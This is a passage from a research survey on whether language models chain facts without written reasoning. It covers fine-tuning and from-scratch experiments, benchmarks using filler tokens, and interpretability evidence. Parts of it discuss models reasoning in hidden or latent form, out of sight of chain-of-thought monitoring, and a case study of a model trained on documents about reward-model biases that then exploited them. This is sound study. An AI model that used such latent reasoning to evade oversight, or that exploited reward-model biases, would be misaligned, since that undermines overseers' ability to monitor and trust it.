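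They set aside 5% of the 40,000 basic facts. Training included these facts individually but never as part of a chain. For the other 95%, training also included some of the two-hop facts that follow from them. They could then test the model on new chains of facts that had appeared in other chains during training, and on chains of facts that had appeared only individually.

The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on the first test was at most 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement called grokking. Based on the dataset and batch sizes, the model needed about 23 epochs to memorize the data and more than 1,000 to generalize on the first test. Its accuracy on the second test was still zero after two million steps.

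The speed of generalization depended on the ratio

$$\phi=\frac{\text{two-hop facts in training}}{\text{basic facts used in chains}}.$$

In the run just described, $\phi$ was 7.2. When $\phi$ was 18, accuracy on new chains reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting the training data, so the long delay is not inevitable. Multiplying the number of entities while holding $\phi$ fixed did not change the pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of data matters, not its total size.

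The ratio $\phi$ is hard to separate from two other quantities. It is also the average number of training chains in which each of these facts is the second step, and it determines the share of possible chains used in training. Each entity has 20 facts, so the highest possible $\phi$ is about 19, and training at $\phi = 18$ covers about 95% of the possible chains.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting what the model has to store. With $N$ basic facts, a model that memorizes everything stores $(1+\phi)N$ items. A model that chains facts stores each basic fact in its lower layers, for the first step, and again in its upper layers if the fact is ever used as a second step, so it stores at most $2N$ items. For 38,000 basic facts and a ratio $\phi$ of 7.2, memorizing takes about 312,000 items and chaining at most 76,000. The model memorizes first because that is quicker to learn, but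 weight decay, which keeps parameters small, gradually pushes it toward the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay sped up the change.

The account also explains the zero on the second test. If a fact is never the second step of a chain in training, nothing trains the model to store a copy of it in its upper layers. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this by removing certain facts from the second position in all training chains. The models then failed on new chains that ended with those facts, even when the facts had appeared as first steps in training. After longer training, however, the models could use a fact they had seen only on its own as the first step of a chain.

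Wang and colleagues got a different result when models had to compare two entities. They gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained models to state which of two entities had the higher value. The models learned to compare even entities whose values had never been used in a training comparison. The model can look up both values in the same layers because neither lookup depends on the other, so it needs only one copy of each value.

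This success is hard to reconcile with Allen-Zhu and Li's near-chance results on majors. Wang and colleagues used 20 possible values instead of 100, trained far longer, and mixed basic facts and comparisons from the beginning, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li taught the facts before the comparisons. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out some entities' values and gave only comparisons between those entities and others. The model had to use these comparisons to compare two entities whose values it had never seen. It answered correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and had inferred most of the missing values. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given facts in the prompt, scored at most 37.3%. Those were 2024 models with no training on the task, so the comparison mostly shows how much a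 specialized model can infer from its training data.

A model can answer new chains accurately without finding the bridge entity. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added training chains that used the set-aside facts only as second steps. Accuracy on the test chains rose late in training, as in grokking, but the researchers could not read the bridge entity from the model's middle layers. When they later taught this model new facts, it memorized them but could not chain them. Models that recovered the bridge entity could use new facts in at least some chains. Testing a model on facts added later can therefore reveal a shortcut that the original test misses.

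### The data needed for longer chains

Yao and colleagues measured how many training questions a model needs as chains of relations get longer. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people, each linked to others by up to 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The profiles contained every basic fact. The training data also included questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and the test used new combinations. The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among those tried, that brought accuracy above 80%.

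| Steps in the chain | Questions needed | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% | 4.9% with 100,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 6.3% with 1,000,000 |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, based on three chain lengths, and two-hop questions may need fewer than 20,000 examples. But the ability appears so abruptly that an experimenter with half the necessary data would see almost no sign of it.

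Models need so many four-step questions mainly because relations can be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-step chain, 20,000 questions were enough. Teaching a model two-step questions first, then three-step and four-step ones, also reduced the number of four-step questions it needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped much less.

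*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) analyses a related two-hop task mathematically. If a model generalizes only by recognizing parts that behave alike in its training data, the number of examples it needs grows as $n^c$, where $n$ is the number of distinct tokens and $2 \le c < 2.5$. In an experiment with 50 tokens, the model abruptly began to succeed at about 20,000 examples.

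Longer chains may also require more layers. Yao and colleagues prove that, if a model's attention does not depend on which person the question names, some sets of relations require

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers for $k$ steps, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ the width of the model and $H$ the number of attention heads. This has little practical force. For a model of GPT-2's size with 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would not require even a second layer until a chain had more than a million steps. The better evidence that depth matters is their experimental finding that the model looked up successive people in successively deeper layers.

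### Comparing the two approaches

| | Fine-tuning an existing model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Complete for the new facts, almost none for earlier knowledge | Complete for all facts |
| Realism | A pretrained model, but an unusual way to learn facts | Facts learned in pretraining, but from very artificial text |
| Scale | Up to large commercial models | Usually well under a billion parameters |
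| Language ability | Can answer varied questions and write out steps | Only what the training text teaches |
| Cost | Low per run, even for a large model | Low per step, but sometimes millions of steps |

Researchers who train a model from scratch control all of its training text, so they can remove one fact from one position in every chain, as Ye and colleagues did. No one can do that for Llama 3, whose training text may contain thousands of sentences about Scala.

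Some controls are harder to run on models with limited language. Balesni and colleagues could check that a model had learned both facts by asking it to write out the steps, but a model that has seen only strings of three or four tokens cannot do this without special training. Researchers also cannot use such a model to test whether an ability carries over to new wording or other tasks.

Small models are cheap to train, but the cost grows with long training runs. Two million steps at Wang and colleagues' batch size of 512 is about a billion examples, though each is only a few tokens long. Training a realistically sized model from scratch for every version of an experiment would be far too expensive. Wang and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same, and Yao and colleagues still saw the large data requirement in versions of GPT-2 with up to 770 million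 parameters. These models are still tiny by current standards, and Balesni and colleagues argue that such experiments differ too much from the training of leading models to settle what those models can do.

### Agreement on reversal

The two approaches agree best on the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies that began with the person's name. The training data also included questions that asked for a person's name given one or more attributes, but only for half of the people. On the other half, accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. The models had examples from 50,000 people, so they had far more opportunity to learn that facts can be reversed than GPT-3 had from 30 celebrities. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the name.

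Reversed text also works in fine-tuning. Golovneva and colleagues raised accuracy on invented facts from 0% to between 70% and 100% by training on reversed copies that kept names or short passages intact. Allen-Zhu and Li go too far in calling the failure to reverse facts a fundamental limitation of left-to-right models, since Wang and Sun later trained such models from scratch to do so when every name was a single token.

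### The apparent disagreement on chaining

Models trained from scratch can chain facts almost perfectly, while models fine-tuned on two invented facts usually fail, but these results come from different tests. In the fine-tuning experiment with Russ and Hay, the facts in the test chains had never been part of a two-hop question during training. Wang and colleagues' models also scored zero on this kind of test. Their near-perfect scores, like those of Yao and colleagues' models, were for facts that the models had already used in other chains. In Yao and colleagues' two-hop training set, each fact used as the second hop appeared in about ten questions on average.

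The ratio of two-hop to basic facts, $\phi$, also differs greatly. Balesni and colleagues' demonstrations contained 450 two-hop facts and 900 basic ones, so $\phi$ was 0.5, while the lowest ratio Wang and colleagues tried was 3.6. By Wang and colleagues' way of counting, a model that memorized the demonstrations would store 1,350 items. A model that chained them would store just as many, because it would need the 900 basic facts and second copies of 450 birthplaces. Storage savings would therefore not favor chaining. This count is only a rough guide for a large pretrained model trained for one epoch, but it suggests that more wordings of the same 450 chains would not have helped.

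The random links in Wang and colleagues' data also make each entity the subject of 20 facts and the object of about 20, while Hay is the subject of one and the object of one. To test whether this matters, an experimenter could fine-tune a model on invented people with many relations to one another, raise $\phi$ above 3.6, and keep some facts out of all the training chains. If the model could chain the facts that appeared in training chains but not the others, the results of the two approaches would agree.

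Pretrained models can nevertheless chain an invented fact to a real one, and work by He and colleagues offers a partial explanation. They took models trained from scratch that had learned to chain facts, and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts, and the chains that follow from the old facts. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first step and an old fact as the second, but they could not use a new fact as the second step, even though they found the right bridge entity. The semi-synthetic test by Balesni and colleagues puts the invented fact first, which is the easier position.

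The models of He and colleagues reuse the same layers several times, so in principle the second step could draw on the same stored facts as the first. Their failure suggests that storing facts in the wrong layers is not the only obstacle. But Zhang and colleagues found that reusing layers helped with facts the model had seen only individually. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that passing both internal states and token representations back through the model led to faster learning and better generalization on two-step and three-step chains. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies similar models and distinguishes between two abilities that a model could have separately, chaining facts in new combinations and handling longer chains than any in training.

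Feng and colleagues' mayor experiment is harder to explain, because OLMo-7B did use a new fact as a second step. The model may have learned in pretraining to treat a name it has inferred like a name it has read. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* reports signs of this in pretrained models, based partly on how they repeat words. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, two-hop reasoning fails unless training includes statements that map each bridge entity to itself. Such statements cannot be a general requirement, because Wang and colleagues' models learned to chain from two-hop examples alone. The scoring also differed, since OLMo only had to rank the right mayor highly among 20 names.

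### Designs in between

Experimenters can make fine-tuning more like pretraining by adding ordinary text. In the chatbot study, Berglund and colleagues added text from OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web pages used to train GPT-3. Accuracy fell only modestly even with 80% web text, but one document in five was still about the chatbots, whereas a real pretraining corpus might contain a few relevant documents among billions. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that large differences from pretraining remain.

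Continued pretraining trains an existing model on a much larger body of new text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) presents EntiGraph, a method that picks out the people, places and other entities in a set of documents and has GPT-4 write about how they are related. It turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the result and asked it questions about the source documents without giving it the documents. Its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same work, reports that the model gained 80% as much from this training as it would have from having the documents available when answering. Training on simple rephrasings of the documents did not produce similar gains.

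When used to test out-of-context reasoning, EntiGraph has the same problem as careless rewording, on a larger scale, because it is designed to connect entities. The source documents are also real, so Llama may have already known some of the answers. An experimenter could avoid both problems by inventing documents that each contain only one of the two facts and running EntiGraph on each document separately.

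## Tests of released models on real-world facts

Testing a released model on facts it learned in pretraining requires no fine-tuning, so experimenters can't choose a bad learning rate or damage what the model already knows. Each fact has usually appeared in many contexts in the training text, and experimenters can test the strongest models available, including those whose parameters are secret. But they give up most of their control over the experiment, because they don't know what the training text contained and can't train a control model that lacks one of the facts. As with the celebrity-parent test, a score may depend on sentences that nobody outside the company that trained the model has seen.

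### The compositionality gap

A model can fail a two-hop question simply because it doesn't know one of the facts. Press and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, set such cases aside. Their compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers both one-hop questions correctly:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{N(\text{both facts known, two-hop answer wrong})}{N(\text{both facts known})}.$$

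Suppose a model answers 200 two-hop questions without CoT, along with the one-hop questions they depend on, and the results are as follows.

| One-hop answers | Questions | Two-hop right | Two-hop wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| One right | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Neither right | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Total | 200 | 55 | 145 |

The gap is 72 out of 120, or 60%. Dividing by all 200 questions would give 36%, so a report of the gap should state the denominator. The gap can also stay the same while accuracy improves. If a better-informed model knew both facts for 180 questions and answered 72 of those correctly, it would get more questions right overall, but its gap would still be 108 out of 180, or 60%.

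The gap is calculated as if all 48 right answers in the top row came from chaining the two facts. The other rows suggest that some did not, since the model got 7 of those 80 questions right (about 9%) without showing that it knew both facts. If it guesses or recalls memorized answers equally often in the top row, it chained the facts in about 34% of those cases, not 40%. Even 34% may be too high, because the top row probably has more questions about well-known things, and the model is more likely to have memorized their answers.

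### Removing the shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to remove such answers in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025. One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Because Johansson is American, a model could give this answer without knowing her birth year or anything about the Olympics.

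The first step is to drop every question whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text. This removes the Johansson question, because many articles mention both her and the United States. If a model's training text is secret, the check has to use other large collections of text instead. It can also miss passages that use a nickname or another language.

The next step is to remove answers that the model could guess. "The United States" is a good guess for many questions that ask for a country, no matter which person the question names. Researchers can detect such guesses with the partial questions described earlier.

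The other two conditions concern the model's replies. A question counts only if the model answers both one-hop questions correctly, as in measurements of the compositionality gap. A reply that states the bridge entity does not count as a success, because a model that writes "1984" before naming the country has written out the first reasoning step.

Yang and colleagues use the term "latent composability" for the success rate on questions without obvious shortcuts. It is roughly one minus the compositionality gap on those questions. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. A test with equal numbers of both could therefore give an average of about 43%, far from the rate for either type. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that earlier studies found two-hop failures to be inconsistent across domains.

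Part of the difference may arise because almost any article about a person suggests a nationality, whereas the birth year may appear only once. Models may therefore retrieve the country at an earlier layer, leaving more layers for the second step.

Famous people appear alongside many things, so excluding every pair that may have appeared together in training probably leaves a more obscure set of questions. The filters also discard questions that a model would have answered by chaining, since a model does not necessarily rely on having seen two items together. The scores are good evidence that models can chain some real facts, but they do not estimate how often models do so in ordinary use.

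### The 19-model test

Balesni and colleagues compared models with and without CoT on a dataset of 71,569 real-world questions compiled by Biran and colleagues (2024). A typical question is who founded the record label of the band The Centurians. For each model and question type, Balesni and colleagues drew 1,500 questions at random and kept only those for which the model knew both facts needed to answer, such as the band's label and the label's founder.

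The paper gives the number of models as 19, but its list of versions has 18 entries, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It leaves out models such as OpenAI's o-series because they cannot always be stopped from reasoning before they answer.

They also dropped any question that a model could answer from a partial version of it. One partial version of the record-label question leaves out the band, and the other leaves out the label and so asks who founded The Centurians. Unlike Yang and colleagues' filters, this filter does not check whether the band and the label's founder appeared in the same text, and a page about the band might well mention the founder.

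Models did better with CoT than without it, and the difference seemed to shrink in larger models. This could mean that larger models are better at chaining, but they also memorize more. The filters make the comparison harder to interpret because they leave each model with a different set of questions. They keep more obscure questions for a model that can recall more obscure facts, and remove more easy questions for a model that guesses well from partial questions. Rescoring all the models on the questions that passed the filters for every model would help, if enough remained.

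The prompt told the models that there was always an answer and that they should give their best guess if the question was ambiguous. This reduces refusals, which could otherwise look like failures to reason, but it also encourages guessing.

### Unlikely combinations

In January 2026, Greenblatt instead asked questions that combine facts with no natural connection. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Many texts give Tesla's age at death and many list atomic numbers, but hardly anyone would have a reason to connect Tesla with the matching element.

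The first step in a question usually produces a whole number, such as a person's age at death, an element's atomic number or the number of representatives a state has in Congress. The next step uses that number, n, to identify the element with that atomic number, the nth state to join the US, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 + n. Longer questions then ask for the state's motto or flower, or when the winner was born.

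The guessing baseline is below 5%, and Greenblatt applied the same limit to the intermediate values. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which are so common that a model may treat them almost as another name for the person, leaving the question with one hop fewer than it seems to have.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the one-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing. Missing facts therefore explain very few of its failures without written reasoning. Older models may know less, so missing facts could partly explain GPT-4's score of 9.7% on two-hop questions.

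Greenblatt added filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question in some prompts. The model then had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Its three-hop scores are too close to the guessing baseline to be strong evidence, but the others are far above it. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

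If each extra link had the same chance of success, the three-hop score would be the square of the two-hop score. For Gemini 3 Pro with filler, that gives 36%, close to the actual 34%. Without filler, it gives 21%, compared with an actual score of 18%. The same calculation predicts about 22% for four-hop questions with filler, but Gemini scored near chance. The model may run out of layers after two or three lookups, though the types of question also vary with the number of hops.

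Greenblatt also ran a test in which the prompt contained a table of all the possible facts for each step. With the question and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The number of steps was therefore not an obstacle in itself. Recalling a fact from the parameters may take more layers than finding it in a table, which would leave room for fewer steps.

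Models combined facts more accurately when they could recall each one independently. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, but 7.3% of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number equalled a similar sum. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0% on the same two tests. Opus 4.5 can almost always name an element from its atomic number, so its main difficulty seems to be recalling a fact from a number it has just worked out. The two tests used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

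### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Counting to 300 might help because the model processes every token before it answers, so the added tokens give it more places to do computation. The numbers contain no information about the question, and the model can't use them to write down an intermediate result because the prompt supplies them. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can read only what lower layers have computed, so filler allows more work in parallel but not a longer sequence of steps. The model might use the extra positions to try several lookups at once.

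Repeating the question several times helped about as much. A left-to-right model processes the first copy before it has access to the end of the question, but it has access to the whole question when it processes the second. Repetition may also partly substitute for worked examples. Five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's score on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt had no examples. With ten examples and five copies, it scored 85.7%.

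Greenblatt thinks the scores with filler are more representative for judging risk, since a deployed model usually has plenty of other text in its context that it could use in the same way. The scores without filler are fairer for comparisons with older studies. A report should give both, especially since his chart of a wider range of models shows each model's best result from filler, repetition or neither, which favours models whose scores vary more.

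Filler can also help with tasks other than chaining facts. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Many improved, with the largest gains in Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, going from 98.5% to 100% on multiplication, and GLM-5 showed no significant change on either task. An experimenter who tests only one model with one kind of filler could easily miss the effect.

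### Keeping reasoning out of the reply

Hidden written reasoning is a particular problem with recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company trains its reasoning models to think before they answer, and that they can produce a long internal chain of thought.

Greenblatt wrote the beginning of Gemini 3 Pro's replies, as described earlier, and put 20 worked examples in every prompt because they greatly reduced how often the model reasoned. He also limited replies to 20 tokens, which left little room for hidden steps. Removing the limit barely changed the results, which suggests the model was not using extra tokens to reason.

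He puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a bit under 10%, partly because the model scored near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4.5 could answer these easily with written reasoning, so Gemini should have done much better if it had been writing out its steps in hidden text. Any no-CoT test can include a few questions that a model can answer only with CoT, since a high score on them would suggest hidden reasoning.

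Some services don't let the experimenter write the beginning of the reply. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* marks the affected models and warns that selection effects may have distorted their results. It therefore uses its results to compare each model with and without filler, not to rank models.

Discarding replies in which a model reasons before answering can create a large selection effect. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions immediately, gets 45 of them right, and reasons before answering the other 40. Its score is 75% if those 40 are discarded and 45% if they are counted as wrong. The discarded questions are probably harder than average, so 75% is likely to be too high. Greenblatt counted such replies as wrong, which is safer for showing that a model can do something but may understate how well it does.

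### GPT-6 Astra

Subramani tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 24 prompts. Four of the questions form a series, each adding a step to the beginning of the one before. To answer the shortest, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade instead of naming it.

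| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The last three steps are identical in all four versions, so the series shows how accuracy changes as the chain gets longer. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% is too large to be. But fifty samples of one question test only one chain of facts, and another chain of the same length might give different results.

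The longer versions may also contain a shortcut. Few international airports are named after inventors, so a model might identify the right one without working out which capital the question means. If Astra always did this, the extra steps should not have lowered its accuracy, unless the longer description confused it. Asking the question without mentioning the river or the capital would test for the shortcut. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps on some questions, but thinks this is unlikely for most of them.

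Both models scored 0% on a cipher they had to decode from a single worked example. This is some further evidence, beyond the reported count of zero reasoning tokens, that Astra was not writing out its steps. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani says the study was not very systematic and that the hop counts on its charts may be off by one, so the estimated limit of four to five hops is approximate.

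Astra may also differ from earlier models in its design. Subramani describes it as a looped transformer, which sends its internal states through some of its layers more than once, although Raschka, who writes about machine learning, refers to "architecture rumors". Subramani suspects that looping helps with chaining, perhaps because it gives the model several chances to look up a fact in its early layers. Subramani reports that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to the model being more intelligent, but does not consider this an explanation. If Astra does loop, a count of zero reasoning tokens still rules out written steps but not repeated passes through its layers, so its scores would be hard to compare with those of models that go through their layers only once.

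### How far novelty can replace a search of the training text

Greenblatt's method uses arbitrary combinations, which are unlikely to appear in anyone's training text. This gives it an advantage over searching for passages that mention both items, since a search covers only the text that the researchers have. Chance appearances do little harm. For example, Tesla's name has probably appeared near the right element somewhere, but it must have appeared near copper far more often, so a model relying on association would usually give a wrong answer.

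However, the whole chain has to be unusual, and some of Greenblatt's chains are not. Three of the ten random two-hop questions he published do not begin with an unrelated fact. One asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union. A page about West Virginia could easily give both its order of admission and its motto, so a model might connect the two directly. If three in ten questions were like this and Gemini 3 Pro had memorized all their answers, it would still have answered about 43% of the others correctly, so the conclusion that it can chain two facts still holds.

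The three-hop scores are weaker evidence. Gemini correctly answered a question about the flower of the state whose position in the order of joining the Union equals Pushkin's age at death. The model has to find the age, but it may then get from the number to the flower without identifying the state. A right answer is good evidence of two steps, but not necessarily of three. A claim about three steps would need each pair of neighbouring steps to be as unlikely a combination as Tesla and an element.

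Questions also lose their novelty once they are public. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without CoT, and proposed some test questions. The hardest is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler, compared with 36.0% on Greenblatt's new questions of the same type. Someone could have posted the answer in the intervening three years, but a model should not need filler to recall a memorized answer, and Gemini was right only 20% of the time without it. Greenblatt thinks this question may be easier than most.

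Both researchers tried to keep their questions useful for testing later models. Greenblatt published the code that generates his sums of facts but not the questions themselves, and Subramani left the answers out of the forum post. If a question's answer is not online, using an unlikely combination of facts protects against memorization better than relying on an incomplete search. A model could still guess the answer, so the experimenter also needs partial questions and a baseline for the most common answers.

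## Evidence from model internals and training-data attribution

When a model names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model first identified the performer as John Lennon. They can look for a representation of Lennon in the model's internal states, change those states to see whether the answer changes, or estimate which training documents made the answer more likely. All three methods require the model's parameters, so outside researchers cannot use them on the leading proprietary models, which chain the most facts.

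### Reading the bridge entity

At each layer, a model represents every token in the prompt as a list of numbers, called an internal state. The simplest way to read a state is to pass it through the model's output layer, as if it came from the final layer, and see which words score highest. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types.

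One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The researchers measured the log-probability of the first token of his name at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then changed the phrase so that it no longer referred to him, replacing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model identifies the singer, his name should score higher with the original phrase. By chance, this would happen half the time.

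When Yang and colleagues replaced the song, the effect occurred at the best layer for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the relation, it occurred for 63% and 76%. They consider this substantial evidence that the models perform the first hop.

Replacing the relation is a useful check because it keeps the song title and so controls for a simple association between the title and Wonder. But a model could pass both tests without combining the two clues if "singer" made all singers more likely and "Superstition" made everything about Wonder more likely. A stricter test would check whether the two clues together raise Wonder's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A tiny rise also counts the same as a large one in the percentages.

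In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used a method called Patchscopes, which copies a state from the two-hop question into a second prompt to have the model name and describe what the state represents. They removed questions that a model could answer with part of the text missing, then compared the remaining questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

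| Model | Bridge entity readable, right answers | Bridge entity readable, wrong answers | Average first layer, right answers | Average first layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

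The bridge entity was often readable even when the answer was wrong, so finding it does not show that the model completed the chain. It tended to appear later in the failed cases, but only in four of the six models.

Reading a model's internal states can also help locate a failure. In the test with Russ and Hay, the extra loss on the bridge entity suggested that the failure occurred at the first step.

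When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable at about layer 9 and the answer at about layer 13 or 14, as expected if the model took the steps in order. But in *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that on four-hop questions the same model's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions. They suggest that the model recalls likely answers early and selects among them later. The order in which entities become readable is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached its answer.

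A failed reading is also weak evidence that the entity is absent, because the state may encode it in a form the method cannot read. A successful reading could be a false positive. Biran and colleagues inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time, which gives a 32-layer model nearly a hundred attempts to name the entity. Running the same procedure on states from unrelated questions would show how often the entity is named by chance.

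### Changing a state

Yang and colleagues tested whether models use the bridge entity by slightly changing the state in the direction that most increased the score of Wonder's name. They then checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity as

$$C=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(p_i\log q_i+q_i\log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ after the two-hop and one-hop prompts. This measure works even if the model is wrong about who Wonder's mother is, but a rise in $C$ does not mean that the model gave the right answer.

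At the best layer, $C$ rose for 64% of prompts in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yang and colleagues call this moderate evidence for the second hop. Unlike the evidence for the first hop, it did not grow stronger with model size.

The smallest model passed both tests on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. If the two results were independent, it would pass both about 45% of the time (0.71 × 0.64), so the combined score adds little evidence that the model uses the bridge entity on the same prompts where it finds it. Results also varied greatly by type of question. The largest model passed both tests more than 64% of the time on 12 of the 52 types, where 64% is the rate expected if each hop succeeded independently 80% of the time.

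Biran and colleagues made a larger change, called back-patching. They copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue, so it could use the earlier layers again. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. They conclude that models sometimes find the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second step. If so, a model can answer incorrectly even when it has both facts and can find the bridge entity.

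However, Biran and colleagues counted a success if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some successes could be luck. A useful control would count how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer of the same kind, such as another musician's spouse. They acknowledge that the method is not a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

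The clearest example is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original using "features", components that often correspond to a recognizable concept such as Texas. They traced which features contributed to the answer and found one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

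Researchers tested the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model can use the state to find its capital. The experiment does not measure how much the direct path from Dallas to Austin contributed to the original answer. A model can use recall and inference at the same time, so an answer may not come from only one of them.

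In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues separated the effect of training documents from the effect of training a habit directly. Other researchers had trained a model on documents about the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. According to the documents, reward models favour poems followed by a verse about the poem, and recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to add chocolate but not the verse.

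The model added the verse anyway, and suppressing features linked to the documents cut the probability of one such verse from about 48% to 12%. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence on its answer came from paths that did not involve those features. It also seemed to have learned a simple habit of mentioning chocolate in connection with food. Suppressing the features still changed its answer to "vegetables".

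These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model is imperfect and copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the interventions in the original model are better evidence than the traced paths alone.

Replacing a state may also change information other than the bridge entity. As a control, researchers can insert a state for the same entity from a different question, which should leave the answer unchanged. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that the answer stayed the same more than 98% of the time in a model tested on ten-hop chains. Zhang and colleagues used a similar replacement to test whether their small models represented the same entity consistently across contexts.

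### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one document were added to its training data or removed from it, without retraining the model. For a document $z$, the influence on an output is

$$I(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),$$

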